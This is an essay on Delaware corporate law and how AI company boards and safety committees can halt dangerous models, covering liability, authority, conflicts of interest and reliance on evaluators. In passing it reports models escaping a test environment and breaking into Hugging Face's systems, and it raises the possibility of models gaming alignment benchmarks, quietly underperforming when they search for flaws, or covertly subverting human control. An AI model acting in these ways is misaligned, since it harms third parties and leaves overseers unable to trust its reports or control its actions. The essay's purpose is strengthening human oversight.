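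The law is unsettled on whether directors can be liable for ignoring a grave danger that breaks no law. Will wrote that directors are liable only for ignoring violations of the law, and only ones so "obvious and material" that ignoring them shows bad faith. Zurn used a looser test, asking whether the warning showed that the company was "violating the law or otherwise headed for a corporate trauma". A warning that a model was about to help someone kill thousands of people might meet Zurn's test but not Will's.

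On the current cases, directors who receive a serious warning about a model are probably in roughly these positions:

| What the directors do | If the company is breaking no law | If the company is breaking the law |
|---|---|---|
| Discuss the warning and halt | Strong protection | Strong protection |
| Discuss it, add safeguards and leave the model on | Strong protection | Good protection while they make a real effort to comply |
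| Leave the model on because a halt would cost too much | Good protection if they weighed the danger | Exposed to a claim of bad faith |
| Never discuss it | Unclear, and worse if the danger was grave and obvious | Exposed to a claim of bad faith |

The law therefore gives directors a strong reason to investigate a danger, but only a weak reason to halt unless the company is breaking the law. Fear of lawsuits probably won't make AI boards much more cautious. If a board hears that its model is probably dangerous, deliberates carefully and releases it anyway, a Delaware court will usually defer to that decision.

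### Is model safety mission critical?

Delaware courts have given no precise test for a mission-critical risk. Harvard's *The Caremark Rule and Board Level AI Risk Management* finds the term easiest to apply when a company has one line of business and a legal failure could stop it from operating, as at Blue Bell. A developer that sells little except access to its models fits that description well. The courts have also applied the term to a key operation of a company with several businesses, so a large technology group could not easily argue that its AI division is too minor to count.

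If a company uses AI but doesn't develop it, whether its directors can be liable depends on what the system does. The corporate lawyer Patrick Meson argues that boards almost certainly need to oversee AI that makes lending decisions or screens for money laundering, because a failure there involves the company's core legal obligations. A tool that summarises meetings would rarely need board oversight.

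If the risk is mission critical, the board cannot let managers decide when to mention it. The board needs someone responsible for the subject, a schedule of reports, and a way for urgent news to reach directors between meetings. But directors are not liable for what goes wrong merely because the risk is mission critical. The SolarWinds court accepted that cybersecurity was mission critical for an online service provider and still dismissed the case.

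Pierluigi Matera, a law professor, writes in the CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Corporate Oversight in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* that when a company uses AI to decide which warnings reach its board, directors cannot ignore a warning the system never produced, but they may be ignoring evidence that the system is failing. If engineers tell an AI company's board that its safety tests miss dangerous behaviour, that message could be a red flag, even when every test result looks good.

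### Which laws could a developer be breaking?

Because the courts put so much weight on legal violations, a claim against an AI company's board is stronger if the plaintiffs can cite a statute. The most obvious one is California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, known as SB 53, most of which took effect in January 2026. It covers developers that have trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10^26 computing operations. The heaviest duties apply to those with annual revenue above $500 million.

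SB 53 requires large developers to publish a framework explaining how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks, and then to comply with it. It does not forbid the release of a dangerous model or give any official the power to order a halt, but it does turn some voluntary promises into legal duties. Suppose a company's framework says it will not release a model that crosses a certain threshold until specified safeguards are in place. If the directors learn that a model has crossed the threshold without those safeguards and release it anyway, they are knowingly causing the company to break the law, not just taking a business risk. A framework that promises little gives a stockholder little basis for a claim, and a developer can weaken a promise later if it publishes the change and its reasons within 30 days.

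The statute also makes it harder for directors to claim they never saw a warning. Large developers must give certain employees who work on these risks an anonymous way to report serious dangers, and must share the reports and the company's responses with officers and directors at least once a quarter. Developers must also tell California's Office of Emergency Services about critical safety incidents within 15 days of discovering them, or alert an appropriate authority within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The maximum fine is $1 million per violation, which is small for a company of this size. In a derivative suit, the violation would matter more as evidence of bad faith than as a source of damages, most of which would come from the accident itself.

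A developer whose models fall below the computing threshold would need to look at other laws. Unlike SB 53, the EU's AI Act directly requires providers of models with systemic risk to assess and mitigate that risk. A Delaware court would probably treat a knowing breach of that duty as a legal violation, though none of the leading cases involved a foreign AI law.

Voluntary standards provide weaker support. Meson expects courts to judge AI governance against the US National Institute of Standards and Technology's risk management framework, which no federal law requires private companies to follow. Courts may well do so in negligence suits. But when stockholders sued Marriott's directors over a data breach, the Court of Chancery dismissed the claim, partly because the company had failed to meet non-binding industry standards rather than broken a law.

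### What a written warning does to the case

Two hypothetical AI companies receive the same memo from their safety teams, saying that a model already on sale can get around its own restrictions and break into other companies' networks. One board meets the next day, questions the team, and suspends the feature that allows this. The other board's secretary files the memo with the papers for the next quarterly meeting, where nobody raises it. Six weeks later, someone uses each company's model in an attack, and both companies lose customers.

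At the company that acted, the directors can use the memo to show why they gave up revenue and to answer a stockholder who says they panicked. It helps them even though the suspension did not prevent every attack, because the courts forgive a response that falls short. At the company that did not act, the same memo proves when the warning arrived and how specific it was. If the minutes do not mention the warning, a stockholder can ask the judge to infer that the directors chose to do nothing. Stockholders can often inspect board papers before they sue, so the memo may appear in the complaint.

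Stockholders built their complaints against the directors of Blue Bell and Boeing largely on what the boards' papers did not contain, so advice not to have the memo, which a cautious lawyer might give, would have served those directors badly. The Boeing ruling of 2026 also leaves directors with much less reason to fear that frequent reports will become a list of accusations.

It is dangerous to record a warning without the board's response. MoFo's *Red Flags Everywhere!* advises boards to have their minutes show, in summary, that directors discussed a problem, asked questions and directed action. If a board decides against a halt, the most useful additions are its reason, the safeguard it chose instead and the date it will review the decision. A date alone is not enough. The Regions minutes also contained a timetable, which McCormick cited as evidence that the bank had a reporting system.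 She still let the claim of deliberate delay proceed, relying on the former lawyer's draft lawsuit and the regulator's findings.

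## Who has the power to halt, and whose interests count?

A board that discusses a warning and halts a model is in a strong legal position if it had the power to order the halt and acted for a reason the law allows. Both conditions usually depend on documents the company adopted long before anyone worried about the model.

### Where the power comes from

Delaware directors can delegate part of their power to a committee by resolution. Officers get their powers from the bylaws or a board resolution. A company can also agree by contract not to act without someone else's consent. A published safety policy may do none of these things. If a company announces that its head of safety can pause any deployment, but the board never adopted the policy, an executive who wants the model back on could argue that the head of safety only had the power to recommend a pause.

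Only directors can sit on a board committee. If an AI company puts outside scientists or its own engineers on a "safety board", that group needs some other source of authority.

Small defects can invalidate a well-reasoned decision. Suppose a board gives a five-member committee the power to delay new releases. Under Delaware's default rules, three members make a quorum and a majority of those present can decide. Two members hold a call with a lawyer and order the company to withdraw a model that customers already use. Without a quorum, the committee has not acted. Even with one, it could not have ordered the withdrawal, because the board gave it power only to delay new releases.

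Delaware courts have also treated the acts of a special meeting as void when a director did not get the notice that the bylaws require. Regular meetings are treated less strictly. In *Klaassen v. Allegro* (2014), directors of a software company secretly planned to fire its chief executive and did so at a regular meeting. The Delaware Supreme Court held that they did not have to tell him the agenda in advance. Any deception could make the firing voidable, but he had gone along with it for months before suing and so lost the right to object. A board that plans a halt without telling its chief executive might survive a challenge on the same grounds, but it would be relying on the executive to delay.

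Most defects are easy to repair. The full board can vote again, and Delaware's statute has a procedure for ratifying acts that lacked proper authority. The main risk is that staff may refuse to carry out the order in the days before the repair.

The same problem arises when someone claims authority to skip a safety review. In a video deposition in Musk's lawsuit, OpenAI's former chief technology officer, Mira Murati, said Altman had wrongly told her that the company's lawyers had cleared a model to bypass an internal safety board. Dupré (2026) reports in *Under Threat of Perjury* that Murati did not believe he was telling the truth. If only written clearance had counted, she would not have had to judge whether to believe him.

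### Whose interests may directors put first?

Directors of an ordinary Delaware corporation may consider people outside the company, but they need to connect that concern to the company's own interests. Chancellor William Chandler explained why in *eBay v. Newmark* (2010). The classified-ads site craigslist charged for few of its listings, and its two controlling stockholders wanted to keep it that way. eBay owned 28.4% of the company and had launched a competing site. The two men adopted a plan that made it harder for eBay to sell its stake as a block, which they defended as a way to protect craigslist's community culture. Chandler struck down the plan because he would not accept as a justification a policy that "seeks not to maximize the economic value" of a for-profit company for its stockholders.

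The craigslist case threatens safety halts less than it seems to, because Chandler was reviewing a defence against a particular stockholder, which Delaware judges examine more closely than an ordinary business decision, and he did not order craigslist to start charging. Directors who halt a model can nearly always cite lawsuits, regulators, lost customers or the cost of an accident. They get into trouble when they deny that these business risks matter. A chief executive who announces a halt "whatever it costs our stockholders" gives a plaintiff the kind of admission that hurt craigslist. A sentence in the minutes connecting the danger to the company's long-term value would avoid most of the problem, as long as the directors believe it.

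Directors of a public benefit corporation have more discretion. Section 362 of Delaware's corporation statute requires a balance between the interests of stockholders, other affected people and the stated public benefit. Section 365 makes the board responsible for that balance but does not set how much weight each interest gets. A director satisfies the duty if the decision was informed and disinterested, and was not one that "no person of ordinary, sound judgment would approve". This test is close to the business judgment rule, but the legislature has put it in a statute that covers decisions weighing stockholders' money against other people's safety.

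Few people can sue over how directors balance competing interests. Section 365 gives the intended beneficiaries no claim against the directors, so someone injured by a model cannot sue them for balancing those interests badly. Under section 367, stockholders can sue only if they together own at least 2% of the shares or, in a company listed on a stock exchange, shares worth at least $2 million if that is the smaller amount.

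Not For Private Gain (2026) puts OpenAI's valuation in March 2026 at $852 billion, so the 2% stake that section 367 requires for a suit over how directors balance interests would be worth about $17 billion. OpenAI reportedly plans to list its shares in 2027 or sooner, and the threshold would then fall to $2 million, which many funds could meet. A stockholder with only a few shares can still allege disloyalty or gross negligence, because section 367 covers only suits over that balancing.

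None of these sections puts safety first. The 2025 letter "Not For Private Gain" pointed out that directors of a public benefit corporation have no primary duty to its mission unless its charter changes the default. OpenAI's charter now changes that default for some decisions.

| Body | What directors weigh before a halt | Who can challenge the weighing |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary corporation | The company's long-term value to stockholders | A stockholder who meets the usual conditions for suing |
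| Public benefit corporation | Stockholders' money, the people affected and the stated benefit | Stockholders with 2%, or $2 million of listed shares if less |
| OpenAI's for-profit company, on safety and security | The mission only | Attorneys general, under their agreements; no court has tested stockholders' rights |
| OpenAI's nonprofit | The mission | Attorneys general |

### The terms OpenAI accepted

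OpenAI's investors wanted a more conventional company. Alnoor Ebrahim of Tufts University explains that a $6.6 billion funding round in late 2024 would have turned into debt unless OpenAI converted to a structure in which investors could own shares with no cap on profits. Ebrahim (2026) adds that they might also have gained board seats. The attorneys general of California and Delaware allowed a version of that conversion in October 2025, in return for commitments set out in the memorandum that the California Attorney General (2025) signed with OpenAI.

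The nonprofit's board granted the Safety and Security Committee its powers in a unanimous written consent dated 15 September 2024. The company that builds the models is a separate corporation, so the memorandum also requires a contract between the nonprofit and the company that gives the committee "an effective approval right" over the company's safety and security actions. Such a contract used to be legally risky, because Delaware law leaves management to a company's own board. In 2024 the legislature amended the statute to let companies promise stockholders that they will not act without consent. The nonprofit is a stockholder, so the amendment probably covers its contract.

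The memorandum mentions both approving and halting releases, but OpenAI has published neither the consent nor the contract, so outsiders cannot tell which power the committee has. The difference could matter because a model that needs the committee's approval stays unreleased without a vote, whereas if the committee can only halt releases, the model goes out if it does nothing. The committee would be safer voting in either case.

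The committee can halt a release that the company's risk thresholds would permit, so an executive cannot defeat a halt just by showing that the model passed its tests. OpenAI must notify California before making material changes to the committee's authority. But Not For Private Gain notes that OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, the policy it uses to decide when a model is safe to release, dates from April 2025 and does not reflect the committee's power to halt such a release. Someone contesting a halt could exploit this mismatch, and OpenAI could remove it by updating the policy.

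On safety and security issues, directors must consider only the mission, which is to ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity. They may not consider stockholders' financial interests or "any other interest." The rule also applies to every decision committee members make in that role.

This changes what belongs in the record. A page on lost revenue helps an ordinary corporation's board show that it was informed, but in the minutes of OpenAI's committee it could be evidence that members considered something forbidden. Members can still discuss how a delay would harm patients or researchers who need the model, since that bears on humanity's benefit. A director could argue that revenue also serves the mission because it pays for safety research, but if that argument works, the rule excludes very little. Minutes that mention revenue should at least explain its connection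 to the mission. Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI’s Restructuring* (2025) asks the attorneys general to require documents, written at the time, showing that the committee considered only the mission.

It is also unclear how the rule fits with section 365, which requires directors to balance three interests. The memorandum relies on section 141(a), which lets a charter change how a board manages the company. A stockholder might argue that a charter cannot remove stockholders' interests from a balance the statute requires. This argument looks weak when an informed and disinterested board approved the halt, because section 365 would probably protect the directors anyway.

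The committee's chair, Zico Kolter, cannot sit on the company's board but may attend all meetings of the board and its committees. He receives everything the directors regularly receive, plus anything else they get about safety and security. These rights reduce the risk that managers tell the company's board about a danger but not the committee, though they do not help if managers tell neither.

Stockholders can remove the company's directors by a two-thirds vote, but those other than the nonprofit cannot remove more than a third of the board in any twelve months. The nonprofit held 26% of the shares when the restructuring closed. If every share carries one vote, removing a director over the nonprofit's opposition would have required about 90% of the other shares. The nonprofit's stake may since have fallen to about 22%, which would lower that figure to about 86%. These votes cannot remove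 anyone from the nonprofit's board, where the committee sits.

### How the committee has used its power

When OpenAI restructured, Robert Weissman of the consumer group Public Citizen called the nonprofit's control "illusory", saying there was no evidence that it had ever imposed its values on the company (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2025).

Kolter testified on 12 May 2026 that the committee had formally requested a delay twice and had met no pushback. His sworn testimony is the best evidence so far that the committee affects releases, and even Not For Private Gain marks OpenAI as compliant on this point. But Kolter spoke of requests, although the committee has the power to require a delay. The difference would matter only if the company refused, because a document requesting a delay would then be weaker than a resolution ordering one.

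The critics also question the nonprofit's independence and capacity. In September 2026, nine of its ten directors also sat on the company's board. The committee's members are part-time directors, and the campaigners found no public sign of staff dedicated to overseeing the company. Under the memorandum, the company must provide the staff and resources the nonprofit reasonably needs, and if the two disagree, the nonprofit's board decides. The nonprofit can therefore fix a shortage itself, but almost the same people would be on both sides of the disagreement. At the Musk trial, Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, described the company as the part of OpenAI that "ensures safety" and the nonprofit as a "grantmaking organization".

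These complaints became more pressing in July 2026, when OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped a test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI said the committee would oversee the investigation, but the public does not know whether anyone told the committee about the earlier warning signs. The campaigners' case rests partly on what OpenAI has not disclosed. The committee may have staff and may have heard the warnings, and OpenAI could settle both questions by publishing a few facts.

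OpenAI has since addressed one complaint. On 9 September, the OpenAI Foundation, as the nonprofit is now called, appointed the alignment researcher Paul Christiano to its board and to the committee. Because he is only a non-voting observer on the company's board, his appointment meets the requirement for a second director who sits on the nonprofit's board alone. *OpenAI Report Card*, a critical assessment published a year after the restructuring, calls this the bare minimum, since nine of eleven directors still sit on both boards. The balance on the committee has shifted more, since two of its five members now have no seat on the company's board if the four earlier members all remain.

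The appointment did not make the committee's decisions easier to see. When OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra on 28 September, its head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar". It had become more persistent at completing tasks, which OpenAI had to weigh against unauthorised behaviour. *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (Beaumont, 2026) attributes the concerns to the company's researchers and does not mention the committee. Management may have decided on the delay without needing a decision from the committee.

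### Anthropic's trust

Anthropic is also a Delaware public benefit corporation, but it separates safety from profit differently. Its Long-Term Benefit Trust holds a special class of shares that lets the trustees elect some of the company's directors, and Anthropic designed the trust so that they would eventually elect a majority. The trustees own no stock in the company. As Anthropic described the trust in 2023, they also receive advance notice of certain major actions, but they cannot veto releases and can only choose directors who might order a halt. A large enough supermajority of stockholders can change the trust's terms without the trustees' consent.

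Decisions about particular models start with management. Under the version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy that took effect in 2024, the chief executive and a designated Responsible Scaling Officer decided whether a model's safeguards were adequate, then shared the decision with the board and the trust before going ahead. In February 2026 Anthropic rewrote the policy and dropped its general promise to stop if safeguards fell behind capabilities. It kept a narrower commitment to delay development if it believes it leads the field and sees a significant risk of catastrophe. The board can still halt a model for other reasons, because its power comes from Delaware's statute, not the policy, but it can now defend fewer halts on the grounds that the policy required them.

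OpenAI's committee can stop a release directly, which is faster than replacing directors, but most of its members probably also sit on the board of the company they are restraining. Anthropic's trustees are further from the business but cannot stop a release themselves, so in an emergency the executives or the board would have to order a halt.

### When a director has a stake

The business judgment rule and section 365 both depend on the people deciding having no serious conflict of interest. A director has such a conflict if the halt would bring a material personal gain or loss that other stockholders do not share, or if the director is beholden to someone who would gain or lose in that way. In the Blue Bell case, the Delaware Supreme Court doubted the independence of a director who owed his career to the chief executive's family.

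A stockholder who objects to a halt will look for directors who own part of a rival, while someone who objects to a release will look for directors whose own businesses buy the model or supply the developer. Shares in the company itself seldom count against a director, and under section 365 they do not by themselves create a conflict of interest in the balancing decision. But under OpenAI's mission-only rule, directors must ignore the value of those shares, so an attorney general might still worry about directors who hold them.

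*Not For Private Gain* lists commercial ties for six of the OpenAI nonprofit's ten directors as of September. One of them, Adam D'Angelo, runs Quora, whose chatbot platform is a major OpenAI customer. *OpenAI Report Card* adds that he and Altman hold equity in Cerebras, a chip company that signed a $20 billion contract with OpenAI. OpenAI named D'Angelo to its safety committee in 2024. A long halt could deprive Quora of a better model or reduce OpenAI's need for chips. Neither effect proves that he would vote differently, and a judge would ask how much each was worth to him.

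The nonprofit has a financial interest. Besides its shares, it holds a warrant that entitles it to more shares if the company's value grows at least tenfold within 15 years. Not For Private Gain raises the concern that the warrant rewards speed and could bias the committee. The directors have no personal conflict, because the money would go to charity and not to them, but committee members should be ready to show that the warrant did not influence them.

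Strong opinions are different from conflicts of interest. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* (2026), Christiano, the new committee member, writes that he sees "a meaningful risk" of a catastrophic loss of control in the very near term. A stockholder might call him biased towards halting. But Delaware judges look mainly for financial interests and personal ties, so he should not lose the business judgment presumption for this belief alone. He would still need to look at the evidence on each model.

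A board usually keeps its protection when one director has a conflict of interest, unless that director controlled the decision or hid a stake the others would have wanted to know about. If disinterested and independent directors were not a majority of those who approved the halt, the board may have to prove that the halt was entirely fair. The judge then looks at fair price, meaning the economic terms, and at fair dealing, which covers who proposed the halt and when, what the directors told one another, and how they approved it.

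Fair dealing would probably matter more for a halt. If a director who owns 5% of a rival proposed suspending a model a week before the rival's launch, the judge would want to know why the suspension had to happen that week. The board would have a good answer if the safety team had asked for the suspension before the director proposed it, and if the team's test results supported the timing.

A 2025 amendment to section 144 of the statute gives many conflicted decisions more legal protection if disinterested directors who know the material facts approve them in good faith and without gross negligence. If most of the board is conflicted, a committee of at least two disinterested directors must approve or recommend the decision. The legislature wrote the amendment for transactions with insiders, so a halt may not qualify, but following the same steps would still give the board good evidence of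 fair dealing.

The minutes should describe each director's interests, with a rough value, before the discussion starts. They should then record whether that director received the papers, spoke, left the meeting and voted. Writing "Mr Smith recused himself" is not enough if he first argued for the halt for an hour. Recusal can also leave a committee without a quorum. If three members of a five-member committee attend and one leaves, the other two cannot act. Delaware allows bylaws that let the remaining members appoint another director for that meeting, and an AI company should adopt such a bylaw in advance.

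A recusal also has to state which role it covers. Christiano advises the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the US Commerce Department, and the OpenAI Foundation says that in that job he will recuse himself from all OpenAI matters and all model evaluations. Its announcement mentions no recusal from his role at OpenAI. If the Commerce Department ordered OpenAI to suspend a model, as it ordered Anthropic to do in June, he could be helping OpenAI decide how to respond to his own employer.

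## Whose advice can an oversight body rely on?

Directors with no conflict of interest still depend on others for their facts, since few can check a model's test results themselves. Under section 141(e) of the Delaware Code, directors are "fully protected" when they rely in good faith on the company's records and on what its officers, employees, board committees and outside experts tell them. A board that halts a model on its evaluators' advice can therefore often defend itself even if the evaluators were wrong.

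The protection covers only members of a board or its committees. A chief executive who acts alone in halting a model on bad advice would have to argue that trusting the advice was not grossly negligent. Section 141 also applies to corporations without stockholders unless their charters provide otherwise, so it probably protects the members of OpenAI's safety committee.

### What section 141(e) requires

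Directors must rely on any adviser in good faith. The CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Experts and the Defense of Reliance in Delaware Corporate Law* (2018) calls this "the most important but also the trickiest requirement". A director who knows that a manager deleted the worst test results from a report cannot rely on that report in good faith, even if its author is well qualified. The same is probably true of a director who commissioned a report to justify a decision already made.

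Directors must also reasonably believe, even if mistakenly, that the matter lies within the adviser's professional or expert competence. Competence in one subject does not carry over to another. A biologist may judge well whether a model's answers would help someone grow a pathogen, but know little about whether the company's filters can block those answers.

Finally, the company must have selected the adviser with reasonable care. Managers can make the selection on the board's behalf, so directors need not interview candidates themselves. A short note of the adviser's qualifications and other work for the company would usually be enough evidence of that care.

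As the statute is worded, the conditions about competence and selection apply only to outsiders. This helps a board that urgently needs an answer from the engineer who ran the tests. But a director who can see that an employee lacks the competence to advise on a question would still struggle to show good faith.

### How a stockholder can defeat reliance

The leading case comes from an early stage of the Disney litigation. Graef Crystal, the pay consultant who advised the board on Michael Ovitz's contract, later said of the severance cost that "nobody quantified this and I wish we had". The stockholders argued that his remark proved the board had been uninformed.

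In *Brehm v. Eisner* (2000), Chief Justice Veasey rejected the argument. He accepted that the cost was material and that someone could have calculated it. But the law presumes that directors relied properly on their expert, and the expert's later regrets do not rebut that presumption. If an evaluator says a year after a halt that she should have run another test, her regret alone would not remove the board's protection.

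Veasey gave six examples of what a stockholder could allege, with specific facts, to overcome the presumption. The halts in the table are hypothetical.

| What the stockholder alleges | How it might arise in a halt |
|---|---|
| The directors did not in fact rely on the expert | The board ordered the halt on Monday and received the report on Thursday |
| They did not rely in good faith | They knew that management had cut the report's main caveat |
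| They could not reasonably believe the advice was within the expert's competence | A contracts lawyer assured them that the model could not copy itself |
| The company chose the expert carelessly, and the directors were at fault | The chair hired a friend's consultancy that had never tested an AI system |
| The missing fact was so obvious that ignoring it was grossly negligent, whatever the expert said | Nobody asked whether the company could switch off one feature instead |
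| The decision amounted to waste or fraud | The directors kept the model off for no reason after learning that the danger had passed |

The most common danger for a careful board is probably that its advisers leave out an obvious fact, because advisers tend to answer the question they are asked. If the board asks only whether a model is dangerous, even an excellent reply may not mention the option of a narrower restriction than a halt.

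Relying on an expert does not always end a case early. Veasey let the Disney stockholders rewrite their complaint, and the new version went to trial, as the Delaware Supreme Court later recounted.

### What to ask each adviser

Technical evaluators should write down what the model did, how often, under what conditions, and what their tests could have missed. They should not have to say whether the model is "safe enough", because that depends on how much risk the company should accept, which the oversight body has to decide.

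An evaluator can be an expert on what happened in a test and still have no proven way to estimate the chance of a catastrophe. Cotra (2026) writes in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that there are no settled methods for measuring whether AI systems might try to undermine human control, and that it is hard to tell whether training has taught models to game the alignment benchmarks that companies report. A board can reasonably rely on an evaluator's observations, but it should treat the evaluator's estimate of the overall probability as an informed opinion, and ideally get another one.

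Security staff can say whether anyone is exploiting a flaw now, whether the company would notice, and how an attacker might get around a narrower restriction. The oversight body decides whether to trust a partial fix in the meantime.

Lawyers should state whether the oversight body has the power to order the halt, and which laws and contracts each option would breach. They should put this advice in a separate document, since lawyer-client privilege may keep it confidential. Their advice can rule out an option that would break the law. Otherwise, legal risk is one consideration among several, and the lawyers should not make the decision for the body.

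The finance department should estimate what each option costs per week and how many customers would leave for good. The board decides how much money a given reduction in risk is worth. OpenAI's committee is allowed to consider only the mission, so it should probably ask something else, such as which research or medical projects would stop.

Many companies have nobody whose job is to speak for the users a halt would affect. A doctor who works with the model every day could do this for a model that hospitals use, and the head of customer support could do it for a coding tool. This adviser should explain who depends on the system and what happens to them if it stops immediately. Someone should also speak for the people the model might hurt, who are often not customers. No adviser is an expert in weighing one group against the other, so the oversight body has to weigh them itself and record how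 it did so.

### Who controls the evidence?

Most of these advisers work for management or get their information from it. Management also decides who may test a model. Ruberry (2026), in *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns*, reports that Anthropic declined to submit its latest model to a leading British AI safety institute in September 2026. An oversight body would have had to overrule management to get the institute's opinion.

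Outside testers have often seen only the final version of a model, shortly before release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that such tests could not have caught problems like OpenAI's break-in at Hugging Face, which arose much earlier in development. Apollo does outside testing and benefits from deeper access, but its point is strong because a model can do damage inside a company long before the public can use it.

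Directors should also ask for the internal version of any report. In August, Anthropic told the public that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa (2026) writes in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that, in the internal version, Anthropic put its central estimate just below two and said the true figure could plausibly be higher. The two versions do not contradict each other, but a director who read only the public one would not have known how close the estimate was to two.

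### What access do outside evaluators get?

In October 2026 Anthropic gave "employee-like access" to a six-person team from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates the most advanced AI models. The team works in Anthropic's offices and uses company equipment. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) sets out what the company looks for in an evaluator, including expertise and independence, and rules out anyone who holds equity in it. According to Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026), Anthropic cannot veto what the team publishes, but EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the company can require the team to redact certain sensitive findings.

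These terms are better than the ones they replaced. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) disclosed in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* that an older agreement let Anthropic veto METR staff's entire review of another part of the August report, though Anthropic redacted nothing.

Redaction can still remove much of the evidence behind an assessment. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states its main conclusions freely, but Anthropic redacted more than half of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR had the right to disclose this and to say whether its findings depended on the redacted material.

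In November, OpenAI named four outside assessors in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Their terms differ:

- Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, gets six weeks with a handful of models, including at least one that OpenAI uses only internally. OpenAI approves its staff, decides on requests for more access and can ask for redactions. Transluce takes no payment and cannot publish results about internal-only models (Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*).
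- Apollo gets six people inside OpenAI for four months, according to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). They will examine whether models try to subvert human control, and whether anyone would notice.
- METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, and can set its own priorities within that run.
- Goodfire, which studies the internal workings of models, will report mainly to OpenAI's own researchers.

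In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) thinks Goodfire's role looks a lot like contract work. He also quotes Apollo's terms, under which OpenAI may not request a redaction simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo cannot publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can disclose the refusal.

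In September, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised "employee-like access", but Transluce says its access is not comparable. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the assessors seem able to talk to employees and that none can read the company's internal messages (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). She said employees "help you find your blind spots". OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to more people and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

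Most restrictions on publication matter less to an oversight body than to the public, because the body can insist on reading unpublished findings. OpenAI's safety committee will receive Transluce's full, unredacted findings, and Transluce can take disputes about access directly to the committee. A body at another company should get the same rights in writing before it needs them. Once the committee receives the findings, though, its members can no longer claim they were unaware of what the findings contain.

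Limits on access are harder for the body to get around. An assessor who never saw the training logs cannot advise on them, and a director who knows this cannot reasonably treat a clean report as covering them. A four-month study is also too slow for a board that must decide this week. The body therefore needs the power to ask its own question of an assessor who is already inside the company, and to order management to hand over whatever the assessor needs to answer it. It should choose an assessor that management does not have to approve, or at least record who approved the choice.

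### Can directors rely on evidence from an AI system?

Evaluators can use AI systems to run tests and to read more transcripts than people have time to read. Directors cannot simply treat such a system as an expert, because section 141(e) protects reliance on officers, employees, committees and any "other person" with the right competence, and a model is not a legal person. Its output might count as one of the company's records, but this is uncertain. It is safer for a named engineer to check the output and present it as their own report, so that the directors rely on the engineer.

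Pierluigi Matera warns about AI that filters reports to the board. His warning applies here too, since directors may learn that a tool meant to find dangers is unreliable.

An AI agent might also do worse work than it appears to. Mowshowitz reports that one question in Apollo's pilot at OpenAI is whether models could covertly work against their developers' intentions, and a board cannot assume that they couldn't. If an agent searches for flaws less thoroughly than it could, its report will list fewer of them, and the board may leave a dangerous model running.

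A second AI system is not a sufficient check on the first, because both may miss the same things. People can plant known flaws and count how many the AI finds, or they can reread a sample of its work. Suppose an AI system reads 10,000 transcripts and flags 12 as dangerous. An engineer rereads 300 of the rest, picked at random, and finds nothing. By a common rule of thumb, up to 1% of the unflagged transcripts, or about 100, could still be dangerous, at 95% confidence. The engineer should report that figure as well as the fact that the check found no problems. The report should also name the model that did the work, especially if it was testing itself or a closely related model.

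### When advisers disagree

In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models in mid-July was low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. Minutes recording only that METR "broadly agreed" would have left out the disagreement about the threshold, which matters because crossing a threshold could have legal consequences under California's SB 53 even when everyone thinks the immediate danger is small.

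Each adviser should state their view in their own words, without a manager summarising it. Someone can then add a short note on whether the advisers disagree about the facts or about how much risk to accept. More testing may settle a dispute about facts, but the oversight body must decide for itself how much risk to accept.

Advisers also change their minds, sometimes after management has commented on a draft. When METR (2026) updated an earlier review of Anthropic's risk reporting, it kept both versions and explained the differences in an appendix. An oversight body can do the same with an adviser's original and revised memos, both dated. If it keeps only the revised memo, a stockholder may suspect that management pressured the adviser.

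A company has reason to keep written dissents on file, even if it worries that a future plaintiff will quote them. Trans Union's directors were worse off because they never learned that most of their senior managers opposed the sale. A director who votes against the majority should also ask for the minutes to record the vote and the reason, since judges may assess each director separately.

Section 141(e) lets directors rely on advice but does not oblige them to follow it. If they depart from it, they can no longer claim to have relied on the expert on that point, and have to defend their own reasoning under the business judgment rule. Suppose evaluators find that a model falls below every risk threshold and recommend release. The board could delay it anyway and explain in two sentences of the minutes that the evaluators tested only the final version and that an engineer had reported unexplained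 network activity during training.

A board that keeps a model running after its advisers recommend a halt needs to give a fuller explanation. It should answer the advisers' main point, name the safeguard it has chosen instead, and ask the advisers to comment in writing on whether that safeguard would work.

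## How can a body act fast and still leave a record?

Collecting written advice from evaluators, lawyers and the finance department can take weeks. But the body may have only hours to halt a model that is breaking into another company's network, even if the advice is incomplete.

The practical answer is to decide twice. First, someone with the authority suspends the system for a short, fixed time and writes down the reason in a few lines. Before that time runs out, the oversight body reviews better evidence and confirms, narrows or lifts the suspension. This fits the duty of care well because far less information is reasonably available in the first hour than after a week.

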